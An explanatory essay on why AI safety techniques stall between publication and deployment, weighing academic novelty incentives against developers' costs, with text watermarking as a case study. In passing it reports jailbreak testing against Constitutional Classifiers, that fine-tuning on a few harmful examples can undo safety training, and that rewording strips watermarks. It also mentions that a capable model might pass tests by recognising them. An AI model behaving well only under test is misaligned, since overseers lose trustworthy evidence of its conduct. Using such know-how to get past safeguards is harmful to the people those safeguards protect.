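# Publication incentives and the deployment of AI safety techniques

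## From a published result to a method in use

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour nobody wanted. Much of it consists of inventing and testing safety techniques, which are methods meant to make a system behave acceptably, or to detect or block unacceptable behaviour or use. University groups, non-profit organisations and developers (the companies that train and offer AI models) all publish such techniques. Researchers get credit for publishing something new, but a new result can easily fall well short of what users need for protection, which is a technique that works dependably, at the scale of a commercial product and at a bearable cost.

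The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, covers five families of technique. Developers can filter dangerous material out of training data. They can train the model to behave well, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. They can run detectors over requests and answers and block what the detectors flag. They can restrict access to the model, and they can share information that helps others defend themselves. Access rules and information sharing depend mostly on company policy, while methods for filtering, training and detection tend to come out of research papers, so any effect of publication incentives should show mainly in those three.

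A technique counts as deployed if it runs in a product that people use, or if it forms part of a developer's routine training or pre-release checks. The practical requirements differ between these settings. A technique built into training changes the model before release, and the developer pays most of its cost once per model. A pre-release check is a test that helps developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. If it raises a false alarm, a few employees may spend an afternoon investigating. A technique that runs on live traffic has to handle every request as it arrives, so its computing cost recurs each time, any delay affects the user, and a false alarm can mean refusing a harmless request.

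A detector that needs a minute per conversation is too slow for live traffic but fast enough for a pre-release check, so a claim that developers have "deployed" a technique means little unless we know where they use it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each described how they screen live traffic, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that surveys these systems. Google DeepMind, for example, uses activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states) to catch people using its Gemini models for cyberattacks.

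### The steps between a demonstration and deployment

Most techniques start with a first demonstration, a result showing that something can be done at all, usually in only a few trials and under chosen conditions. Reliability work may follow, which means testing and improving the method until the people who would rely on it know its failure rate, cost and limits under real conditions and can accept them. The steps have no fixed order, and a technique that fails at one often goes back to an earlier one.

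First, someone other than the inventors has to get the same result. Reproduction means obtaining it again from the paper's description, code or data. Replication means testing the claim with new data, models or experiments. Replication is a stricter test, because a method may work only on the one model its inventors tried.

Another problem is distribution shift, the difference between the data used to develop a method and the data that occurs in use. A detector trained on short English questions will have to handle long conversations, computer code and Portuguese. The Frontier Model Forum lists difficulty with the more complex examples of real use as a limitation of activation probes. Attackers make this worse by looking for inputs that the developers did not think of.

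Researchers outside the AI developers often work on small models, and a method that works well on a small model may not work well on one many times larger. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the field still lacked reliable ways to assess whether alignment training works, which made it hard to predict how current methods would work on more advanced systems.

A technique that works can still go unused because it is too expensive or too slow. Anthropic had this problem with Constitutional Classifiers, detectors that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version added 23% to the computing needed and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which "limited the deployment viability" of the system. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic puts the later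 system's overhead at roughly 1% of compute. Such savings usually involve a trade-off. A detector built on a smaller model uses less compute but is often less accurate, so most of the engineering is finding out how much accuracy is lost with each saving.

A safety method needs maintenance for as long as it is in use. A probe generally needs retraining for each new model version, because it reads internal states that change with the model. Retraining is often quick, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but someone also has to verify that the retrained probe still works. Customers can also change a model if the developer lets them train it further on their own data, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo its safety training.

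Targeted unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, is an example of a technique that has stalled between a published result and a method in use. The Frontier Model Forum classed it as exploratory in 2025. Researchers had shown that unlearning could be done but not that it would last, since further training on a small dataset could bring the removed knowledge back. Developers relied more on safeguards that they could implement and assess reliably.

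### What it takes to know a failure rate

Some arithmetic shows how much separates a first demonstration from a known failure rate. Suppose a technique fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, independently of the other times. The chance that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

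If a technique succeeds in all ten of its trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 26%. A technique that fails one time in four would still pass all ten trials about 6% of the time, so a researcher who has seen only those ten cannot confidently rule out a failure rate that high. The bound falls to 3% after a hundred clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand. Above about 30 trials, it is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting new operations with no complications.

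Showing a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, three hundred times as many as the ten trials. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean a thousand failures a day at a million uses a day.

The formula is also optimistic, since it assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. Attackers violate the assumption altogether, because they choose the conditions. Cunningham and colleagues report that people trying to defeat the earlier generation of classifiers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries, or about one in 53,000, counting only attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The queries were not independent, since attackers learn as they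 go, but if they had been, a test of 3,000 would have had a more than 90% chance of finding none. The testing in the paper involved over 1,700 hours of attempts to break the systems.

A detector can also flag harmless cases by mistake, and the share of harmless cases it flags is its false positive rate. A rate of 1% looks excellent in a paper, where it means two mistakes on a test set of 200 harmless requests, but on a million harmless requests it means 10,000. If the same traffic also includes 100 harmful requests and the detector catches them all, it raises 10,100 flags, of which 99% are wrong. A developer who blocks everything flagged turns away 10,000 harmless requests to stop 100 harmful ones, and one who sends the flags to human reviewers has to pay people to read them all.

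The figures for Constitutional Classifiers show how much lower developers want false positive rates to be. A rate of 0.38% means 3,800 flags per million requests, and the later system's 0.05% means 500. Both rates include correct flags, so the false positive rates are, if anything, lower. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by shadow deployment, which means running a detector on real traffic without acting on its flags. An academic group has no live traffic, so it would have needed a developer's help to make that measurement.

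This is why reliability work takes so many more resources than a first demonstration. The 3,000 trials provide assurance about one condition. A developer who wants the same assurance for each of ten kinds of use needs 30,000 trials, plus thousands of harmless requests to measure the false positive rate, and must repeat much of this testing for the next model. Not every technique needs this much testing; a pre-release check can tolerate far more error if a careful person reviews its results. But where the work is necessary, most of it produces better results for an idea that has already been published.

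### How AI research gets published

In most sciences, journal articles matter most. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that computer science conferences review full papers, and that researchers often rate these conferences as highly as journals or higher. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 26.6% of them, with 17,886 reviewers. NeurIPS, another leading conference, received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, up from 9,467 five years earlier, and accepted about a quarter. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), growth on this scale makes reviewing noisier, partly because the organisers have to recruit less experienced reviewers.

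Peer review works in much the same way at all of them, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* for 2026 describes one version. Authors submit an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, and the reviewers are anonymous too. Reviewers, who are also researchers, score the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and from 1 to 6 overall. Authors then reply to the reviews. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, leads a discussion among the reviewers and makes the initial decision with a more senior colleague. In 2026 the process ran from a deadline of 6 May to decisions on 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*.

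Originality is one of four criteria. Other conferences give it a similar place. CoRL, a conference on robot learning, judges submissions on the "significance and novelty of the results", and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has reviewers rate soundness, significance and novelty separately. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, which adapt the criteria to five types of contribution, state that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method". Under these guidelines, a paper is equally valuable if it offers new insights by evaluating existing methods or demonstrates improved efficiency.

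So reliability work is officially eligible, but the evaluation still has to produce a novel insight, and 3,000 trials confirming that a known technique works as described may not seem to qualify. The overall scale also favors novelty. NeurIPS gives "well-known results" as an example of what earns the lowest score, 1, while "weak evaluation" appears at 2 and "limited evaluation" at the borderline scores of 3 and 4. These are only illustrations on a form and don't show how reviewers actually score. But they fit the novelty norm, the expectation of reviewers, hirers and funders that a paper must offer something new, and many researchers take that norm for granted.

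Authors usually post their papers as preprints, which anyone can read, before reviewers reach a decision. NeurIPS explicitly allows this so that authors can get a date-stamp. The date matters because, under the priority rule, credit for a finding customarily goes to whoever publishes it first. NeurIPS softens this rule a little. For 2026, in most cases, reviewers were not to hold similar work against a submission if that work had appeared online after 1 March, about two months before the deadline. Anything earlier counted as prior work.

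Much safety research never goes through a conference. Developers publish technical reports on their own websites, and researchers post results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers criticise them in the comments. Neither needs a referee's approval, and a developer can adopt a method from either, or from its own unpublished work.

Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) write in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels still treat acceptance at ICLR, one of the big machine learning conferences, as evidence that a paper is good. They fitted a statistical model to the public ratings of 40,458 papers submitted for the 2027 conference. In their simulations, a paper that belongs in the top tenth is rejected one time in four, compared with one in eight in 2023.

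Even perfectly consistent reviews would give little evidence of whether a technique is ready for use. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours per review, and the ICLR papers had about three reviews each, so reviewers spent perhaps nine hours in total on each paper. NeurIPS lets reviewers decide whether to run an author's code and does not require them to read the supplementary material, where the results of a long series of tests would probably have to go. Reviewers can check whether a paper's evidence supports its claims, but they cannot realistically repeat the tests.

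### The question

Researchers can earn most of the credit for a technique when they first demonstrate it, but most of the work of making it dependable comes afterwards. People disagree about whether this reward for novelty is why so many safety techniques stall between demonstration and use. Some argue that it is, because researchers move on to new ideas once they have published, leaving methods that might have worked unproven. Others hold that developers' costs and needs decide what gets deployed, so changing what academics earn credit for would make little difference. Defenders of novelty reply that new ideas deserve their reward because there would be no techniques worth making reliable without them.

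## The view that rewards for novelty keep safety methods unproven

People who blame publication incentives for stalled safety techniques argue that credit for a finding goes to whoever publishes it first, that reviewers ask for originality, and that researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. In their view, researchers therefore put their time into new methods, and few do the slower work of measuring how often a known method fails. Developers then have many promising techniques but little evidence about which ones they could depend on.

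This explanation is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly, but the evidence for its steps is uneven. Economists have observed the effects of researchers racing for credit in another science. The claim that incentives displace careful work rests mostly on mathematical models and interviews, and the claim that this is why developers lack dependable techniques is largely an assumption.

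### Credit for being first

Scientists fought over priority long before anyone studied such disputes. Newton and Leibniz, for example, quarrelled over which of them had invented calculus. A rough justification for the priority rule is that a second announcement of the same finding tells other people little they did not already know.

Suppose one group shows that a probe can spot requests for help with a cyberattack, and another group spends a year measuring how many such requests the probe misses in real conversations. Later papers will cite the first group for the idea. The second group could also claim priority for the miss rate, which nobody knew before. How much credit it gets depends on whether other researchers regard a miss rate as a discovery or as a detail of somebody else's discovery. The priority rule therefore discourages reliability work only when researchers have a fairly narrow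 idea of what counts as a finding.

Structural biology is a good place to measure the reward for being first because laboratories that work out a protein's three-dimensional shape deposit it in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records the dates. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) used the archive to find teams that were racing to solve the same protein. The winners got more attention, but the losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, that scientists think the consequences of losing are catastrophic "when they're probably not".

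Fear of being scooped can still change how scientists work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) tested whether racing to publish first lowers the quality of research. It used the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on largely objective measures of quality, such as resolution. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's future citations from what scientists knew about it beforehand, then compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations. The high-ranked proteins were 60% more likely to attract a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

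Hill and Stein found that the link between promising proteins and poor-quality structures was weaker among structural genomics groups, which are government-funded teams with a mission to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups have less reason to race because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% for everyone else. If the quality was poor because promising proteins are harder to solve, the link should have been just as strong in these groups. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also reported that they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed to be very competitive.

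This is good evidence that rewards for being first reduce the quality of research. But it concerns haste within a project, whereas the complaint about safety techniques is that nobody returns to finish the work. In structural biology, researchers often did return, and later deposits of the same structures recovered most of the lost quality. Doing this work late was wasteful, because improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

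### Paying by the paper

Competition for jobs gives researchers a reason to publish often as well as early. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath also note that the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times as common in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014. This increase suggests that authors think reviewers want novelty, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers reward it.

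A hypothetical example shows how counting papers affects reliability work. Suppose a doctoral student has four years. She can build a new prototype in three months or study the reliability of an existing method in twelve, and reviewers accept a quarter of the papers of either kind. If she builds prototypes, she submits 16 papers and can expect four acceptances, with a 1% chance of getting none. If she does reliability studies, she submits four papers and can expect one acceptance, with a 32% chance of getting none. Reliability studies would match prototypes only if reviewers accepted every one of them, or if hiring committees counted each accepted study as four papers.

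The reviewers in this example have no preference for novelty, but the student still has a reason to build prototypes, because a reliability study takes four times as long and counts as only one paper. A novelty norm makes this worse by lowering the acceptance rate for reliability studies. If that rate were 10%, she would have a 66% chance of finishing with no papers. The twelve months each study takes matter just as much. If better testing tools cut that to four months, then at equal acceptance rates she could expect three papers from reliability studies and four from prototypes, and most of the disadvantage would disappear.

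*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a general economic theory of this kind of problem. It considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In the main version of the model, how burdensome the worker finds the job depends only on total effort, so the tasks compete for attention. Raising the reward for a measurable task makes people work harder on it and less on the others. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may drill tested material and neglect curiosity and writing. If a factory pays by the piece, workers may produce more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

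In the model, the harder a competing task is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no performance pay. Another remedy is to divide the tasks between different people, so that whoever does the measurable task can have strong incentives without neglecting the others.

Hiring committees can easily count papers, but it is hard to tell whether a safety technique is dependable until it has been used on a large scale, long after the committee has made its decision. An employer could address this by paying a flat salary for testing or creating a separate job for it, but no single employer runs academic research, so nobody can redesign researchers' incentives as a whole. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) makes the related argument that, in behavioural, social and biomedical fields where replication is in crisis,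 nobody is explicitly responsible for confirming other people's results or rewarded for doing it. The structural genomics groups have something closer to a separate job with different incentives, and racing seems to have harmed their work less.

### How a scientist gains by being less sure

The philosopher Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, asks how confident a scientist should be before publishing a result. Let p be the scientist's own estimate of the probability that the result will hold up, and let λ(p) be the number of studies the scientist can finish per year at that standard. A higher standard means fewer studies, each further gain in confidence takes more time than the last, and complete certainty would take forever.

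Reviewers accept a correct result with probability β and a wrong one with probability α. An accepted correct result earns credit c_a, and an accepted wrong one earns c_e. The scientist's expected credit per year is then

C(p) = λ(p) × [c_a β p + c_e α (1 − p)]

The social value of the work has the same form, with the values to society, v_a and v_e, replacing the two amounts of credit. Heesen assumes that credit for correct results is proportional to their social value, but that wrong results are worth less to society than to their authors. Other people waste time on an error or act on it, while its author often keeps collecting citations. Heesen proves from these assumptions that the standard earning the most credit is never higher than the one best for society, and is strictly lower except in some special cases.

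Heesen illustrates the trade-off with the speed function λ(p) = 1 − p². To fill in the rest of the formula with invented numbers, suppose that reviewers accept wrong results half as often as correct ones, and that an accepted wrong result earns half as much credit. The scientist then earns the most credit by publishing when 48% sure. If wrong results are merely worthless to society, the best standard for society is 58%, and publishing at 48% loses only about 4% of the social value. But if a published wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, which could easily be true of a safeguard that people rely on, the best standard is 77%, and a scientist who publishes at 48% does more harm than good on average. This hypothetical example shows why the same incentive could matter more in safety research than elsewhere.

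The scientist's best standard differs from society's only because reviewers sometimes accept wrong results, as they are certain to do when they have only a few hours for each paper. Heesen grants that other motives could offset the incentive, since many scientists care about being right, but thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if they offset it exactly.

### How careless methods spread without cheating

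Heesen's scientist is deliberately maximising credit. Smaldino and McElreath show that careless methods can spread even if every scientist is honest and nobody thinks about incentives at all. They simulate 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish the positive results. Each laboratory has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting a true hypothesis, and a level of effort, e, between 1 and 100. Its false positive rate, here the share of false hypotheses that it wrongly reports as true, is

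false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Under Smaldino and McElreath's formulas, a laboratory with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75 has a false-positive rate of 0.8/16, or 5%. Cutting effort to 15 raises the rate to 0.8/4, or 20%. Less effort also makes studies quicker, so the laboratory starts them more often. Its probability of starting one in each round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, where e is effort. Smaldino and McElreath assume that one new hypothesis in ten is true.

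| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Hasty laboratory (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Studies started per 100 rounds | 62.5 | 76.5 |
| Positive results per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Share of positive results that are false | 36% | 69% |

The hasty laboratory publishes two and a half times as much, and most of what it publishes is wrong. After every round, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a successor. The successor inherits its founder's methods with occasional small random changes, much as students learn the methods of the supervisors who had jobs to offer. Because publications determine success, low-effort laboratories have more successors, and average effort falls over the million rounds of a simulation.

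Replication did not stop the decline in effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model. They made every replication publishable, gave it half the credit of a new result, and penalized a laboratory 100 times the value of a finding if the finding failed to replicate. Effort declined more slowly when half of all studies were replications, but it still declined. Some hasty laboratories escaped a failed replication by luck, and those laboratories had the most publications.

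*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent test of the model. Kohrt rebuilt it from the written description and got the same main result, but found a programming error that had prevented a laboratory's interest in replication from affecting its success. With the error corrected, laboratories turned almost entirely to replication for a while, because replications were so easy to publish. They put less and less effort into these replications, and eventually careless new research brought greater rewards again. Rewarding the number of confirmations can therefore produce many of them, but it encourages careless work, as rewarding the number of discoveries does.

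Smaldino and McElreath's real-world evidence is weaker than their model. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24 and showed no sign of improvement, although methodologists had been asking for larger studies since 1962. This suggests that advice alone achieved little, but it does not show the steady loss of care that occurs in the simulations, and they call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive.

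A bigger difficulty is that this model and Heesen's are about false results, while most stalled safety techniques are unfinished. A first demonstration can be correct and still leave the failure rate unknown. Heesen's argument extends to this case fairly naturally if p stands for confidence that a technique will work outside the conditions of the paper. Smaldino and McElreath's formula does not, although their selection mechanism might. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) argues that the mechanism needs only a bottleneck in hiring and a measure of success that people can exploit. Universities fit that description well, but developers fit it less well because they can pay staff to test a technique even if no paper results.

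### When reviewers adapt too

Reviewers in these models follow fixed rules, but in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) they adapt. Authors choose between work designed to please reviewers and riskier exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a quick check for superficial signs of merit. Work designed to please is easier to produce, and as the amount of it grows, reviewers' workload increases and quick checks become more tempting. Quick checks in turn favour work designed to please.

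With the parameters that Liu and colleagues use, authors do better by writing to please reviewers once a quarter of assessments are superficial. Reviewers do better with quick checks once half the authors are writing to please them. Depending on where it starts, the community settles into a state where authors explore and reviewers read carefully, or one where authors write to please reviewers and reviewers check quickly. Neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone. Reviewers accept the same share of papers in both states, but the accepted papers have 40% less scientific value in the second.

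That 40% is an assumption, because Liu and colleagues set the value of an accepted reviewer-pleasing paper at 0.6 and an accepted exploratory one at 1. When they change the 0.6 to 1.2, the second state becomes the better one. They show how a bad state could sustain itself, but they do not estimate whether any conference is in one.

The model also doesn't fit the complaint about novelty neatly, because the work that disappears in it is exploratory research. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which evaluators gave highly novel proposals lower scores. Perhaps the papers that do best are modest variations on a known method, tested on familiar benchmarks. If so, reviewers would be rewarding the appearance of novelty at the expense of both really new ideas and reliability work.

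### What applied researchers describe

Researchers who try to get AI into use describe the pressures in these models. Between March and August 2025, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who develop AI with organisations such as charities, hospitals and conservation groups (*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, 2026). The interviewees are not safety researchers, but they face a similar gap between a prototype and a system that somebody depends on.

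One participant recalled that early on, the only way to publish field work was to "smuggle it in" as an application of a new method. Much of the effort then went into "unnecessary methodological improvements". One of the paper's own authors had added trivial theorems about computational difficulty to satisfy traditional reviewers. Another participant described doctoral students who spend months on engineering "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper", while their peers publish three a year.

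According to these accounts, the novelty norm took time away from field work and also made the published record less useful, an effect the models leave out. Readers could not easily tell which parts of a method mattered in practice and which were there for the reviewers. A developer looking for a technique to adopt would have the same trouble.

But Majumdar and colleagues heard about many other obstacles. Partner organisations ran out of money or could not host the software. One team spent months on a project before learning that its partner had never collected the necessary data. Rangers at a wildlife project said they needed better shoes and guns, not AI. One participant's team gave conservation groups grants to hire people for maintenance, but even that did not work. Majumdar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 72% of such projects never leave research and development, but their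 interviews cannot show how much each cause contributes to that figure. Their participants were also mostly academics, who may notice obstacles to their own careers more readily than problems inside a partner organisation.

### Why safety might suffer more

Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, and a few clear successes are strong evidence that it can. Safety research often aims to show that a system will not do something, whatever its users try. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that research norms built for claims about capability are inadequate for claims about safety.

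Navaie argues that safety research differs from other research in two ways. First, it has to provide evidence that harmful behaviour is absent. A single harmful answer refutes the claim that a model never gives one, but a thousand harmless answers are still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Second, safety depends more on the worst case than on the average. A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but the remaining 0.1% matters most for a safety claim. A capable model might also behave well because it recognises a test, which would make passing weaker evidence than it seems. Navaie concludes that rewarding novelty and rapid publication gives too little weight to rare disasters, and proposes a code of practice for safety research.

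The argument is convincing about how much evidence safety claims need, but its account of what researchers get rewarded for is less complete. Breaking a published defence can be quick, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that no weakness exists, and the break is itself a new result. Ordinary incentives should therefore produce a fair number of attacks, but they give researchers much less reason to spend a year confirming that a defence still holds.

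Navaie's own data fit this reading, but Navaie coded only ten alignment papers: four on reinforcement learning from human feedback, three on safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), two on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), and one on robustness. All four papers on safety evaluation, red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the other six did.

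Navaie also looked at whether each paper mentioned an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study. None of the ten did. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, so researchers seem willing to admit what they have not tested.

The sample of ten papers is too small to establish much. None of them cites an independent check, but the 95% interval for the share of papers that do runs from zero to 27.8%. Navaie was the only coder, so the study could not measure how often a second coder would have disagreed. Navaie describes the results as indicative. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

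The measure also has a problem that a larger sample will not solve. Other teams usually check a result after it is published, so the original paper cannot cite their checks. One would therefore expect a count close to zero even if researchers tested each other's work diligently. The count does show that, in these ten cases, authors published their safety claims without citing an outside check. To find out whether anyone checked the claims later, Navaie would have to examine the work that cites these papers. The pilot also has no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, and it cannot show that rewards for novelty caused the missing checks.

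Even if published checks are rare, safety techniques might be better tested than the literature suggests. Developers can test a technique privately and have little reason to publish the result, especially if it failed. They can also test it on live traffic, which academics lack. Different rewards might well lead universities to produce more reliability studies, but those studies would help developers only if outside researchers can gather the missing evidence and if a lack of evidence is what keeps developers from using the technique.

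## The view that developers' costs and needs decide what is deployed

A few companies decide which safety techniques run in the AI products that most people use, and academic reviewers have no part in that decision. On this view, a developer deploys a technique when it solves one of the developer's problems at a price the developer will pay. Developers would therefore still reject most techniques even if universities published ten times as many reliability studies.

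The most obvious drawback of a safety technique is the computing power it uses. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, says in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a sophisticated method is "no use" if it cannot run at the scale on which people use AI. A technique can also slow down the model's answers, make it refuse harmless requests, make it less capable, or annoy users until they leave.

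*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes three ways a developer can gain from safety research. The research can improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help the company comply with regulation, or make its models more useful, as training on human feedback did.

Much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people who are not the developer's customers. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of harm, of which only $2 million would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits and bad publicity. Society gains $40 million, but the developer loses $8 million. A cheaper version or a large enough fine for leaving the safeguard out would change this calculation, but better evidence that it works would not.

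If developers choose what to deploy based on their own costs and needs, some reliable techniques would go unused because they cost too much, and some unproven ones would be deployed because developers need them. Text watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-written text so that a detector can recognise the text later, provides some evidence of both.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens and picking one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A statistical watermark makes such choices using a secret key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number.

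SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermark, does this with a tournament. The system draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities, computes a score for each from the key and the preceding tokens, and lets the higher score win each match. In a simplified version with one match between two candidates, each word scores 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times in four. If the system happens to draw the same word twice, it has nothing to choose between, and the winner scores 1 only half the time. When c is the chance of drawing the same word twice,

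P(winner scores 1) = ¾(1 − c) + ½c = ¾ − c/4

If "overcast" and "grey" are the only options and equally likely, c is ½ and the winner scores 1 in 62.5% of cases. If the model is 99% sure of the next word, this falls to 50.5%, barely above chance. This is why watermarks are faint in computer code and short factual answers. The key gives "grey" a high score after some words and a low score after others, so the method does not favour it in general.

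Anyone with the watermark's key can recompute each word's score. In text written without the key, about half the words should score 1. Suppose that 60% do in watermarked text, and that the detector may wrongly flag at most 1% of unwatermarked passages. It can then flag a 200-word passage only if at least 117 words score 1, so it would catch about 69% of watermarked passages of that length. It would catch about 95% of 400-word passages, but only 16% of 50-word passages. Rewriting a passage in different words removes the watermark.

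### An accurate tool that OpenAI held back

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT that was 99.9% effective. The tool had been ready for about a year and staff had argued about it for two years, according to the newspaper's account, quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024). One person told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

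A survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to a passage of the same article quoted by the programmer Willison (2024). OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, who were less keen. Digital Trends reports that 69% of them expected false accusations of cheating and that 30% said they would switch to another chatbot. If a tenth of those 30% had left, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its users, while the benefits would have gone mostly to teachers and readers.

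OpenAI gave other reasons in an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It called the watermark highly accurate but said that people could easily defeat it with a translation system or a second AI model. It also worried that the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, and that even a low error rate would produce many false positives across large volumes of text.

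Two of these objections concern reliability, but OpenAI had already been willing to release a much less accurate detector that did not require altering ChatGPT's output. That tool, released in January 2023, was a classifier that looked for signs of AI writing without any watermark. According to Digital Trends, it recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and OpenAI withdrew it within the year. This failure may have made the company more cautious, and it may have judged the newer technique unready. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered.

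Google made the opposite decision about a similar technique. It put SynthID-Text into Gemini in 2024, some months before the paper describing the method appeared in *Nature* that October. To judge the watermark's drawbacks, Google needed to know whether users would notice it, so it compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million live responses with and without the watermark. According to Anthropic's account of the test, Google found no statistically significant difference. The method required very little extra computation, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. Google had a reason to run this test whether or not a journal would publish the result.

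### What changed when the law did

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. A voluntary code of practice describes how. Companies that follow the code are presumed to comply, while those that choose another method have to show that it is equivalent, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). According to the code, no single technique is yet reliable enough.

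Anthropic announced that all new Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), users complained that the watermark would degrade code or enable surveillance, the business press reported cancelled subscriptions, and a tool that claimed to remove the watermark collected over 10,000 endorsements on GitHub within a week.

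OpenAI followed in October with its own text watermarking method, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI is adding it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for eligible users in the EU. Business customers elsewhere can switch it on. Only approved researchers may use the detector. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, but far fewer on mathematics.

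The weaknesses that OpenAI named in 2024 remain. Rewording or translating a text still removes most of the signal, and OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The clearest change between the two decisions is the law, which also covers OpenAI's rivals and so reduces the risk that users will leave for an unmarked chatbot, at least in Europe.

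Legal duties don't explain every case. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company started adding Google's SynthID to images in May 2026. This was over two months before the duty applied. OpenAI may have been preparing for the deadline, but it had marked images with signed metadata since 2024, when it said it considered images and audio riskier than text.

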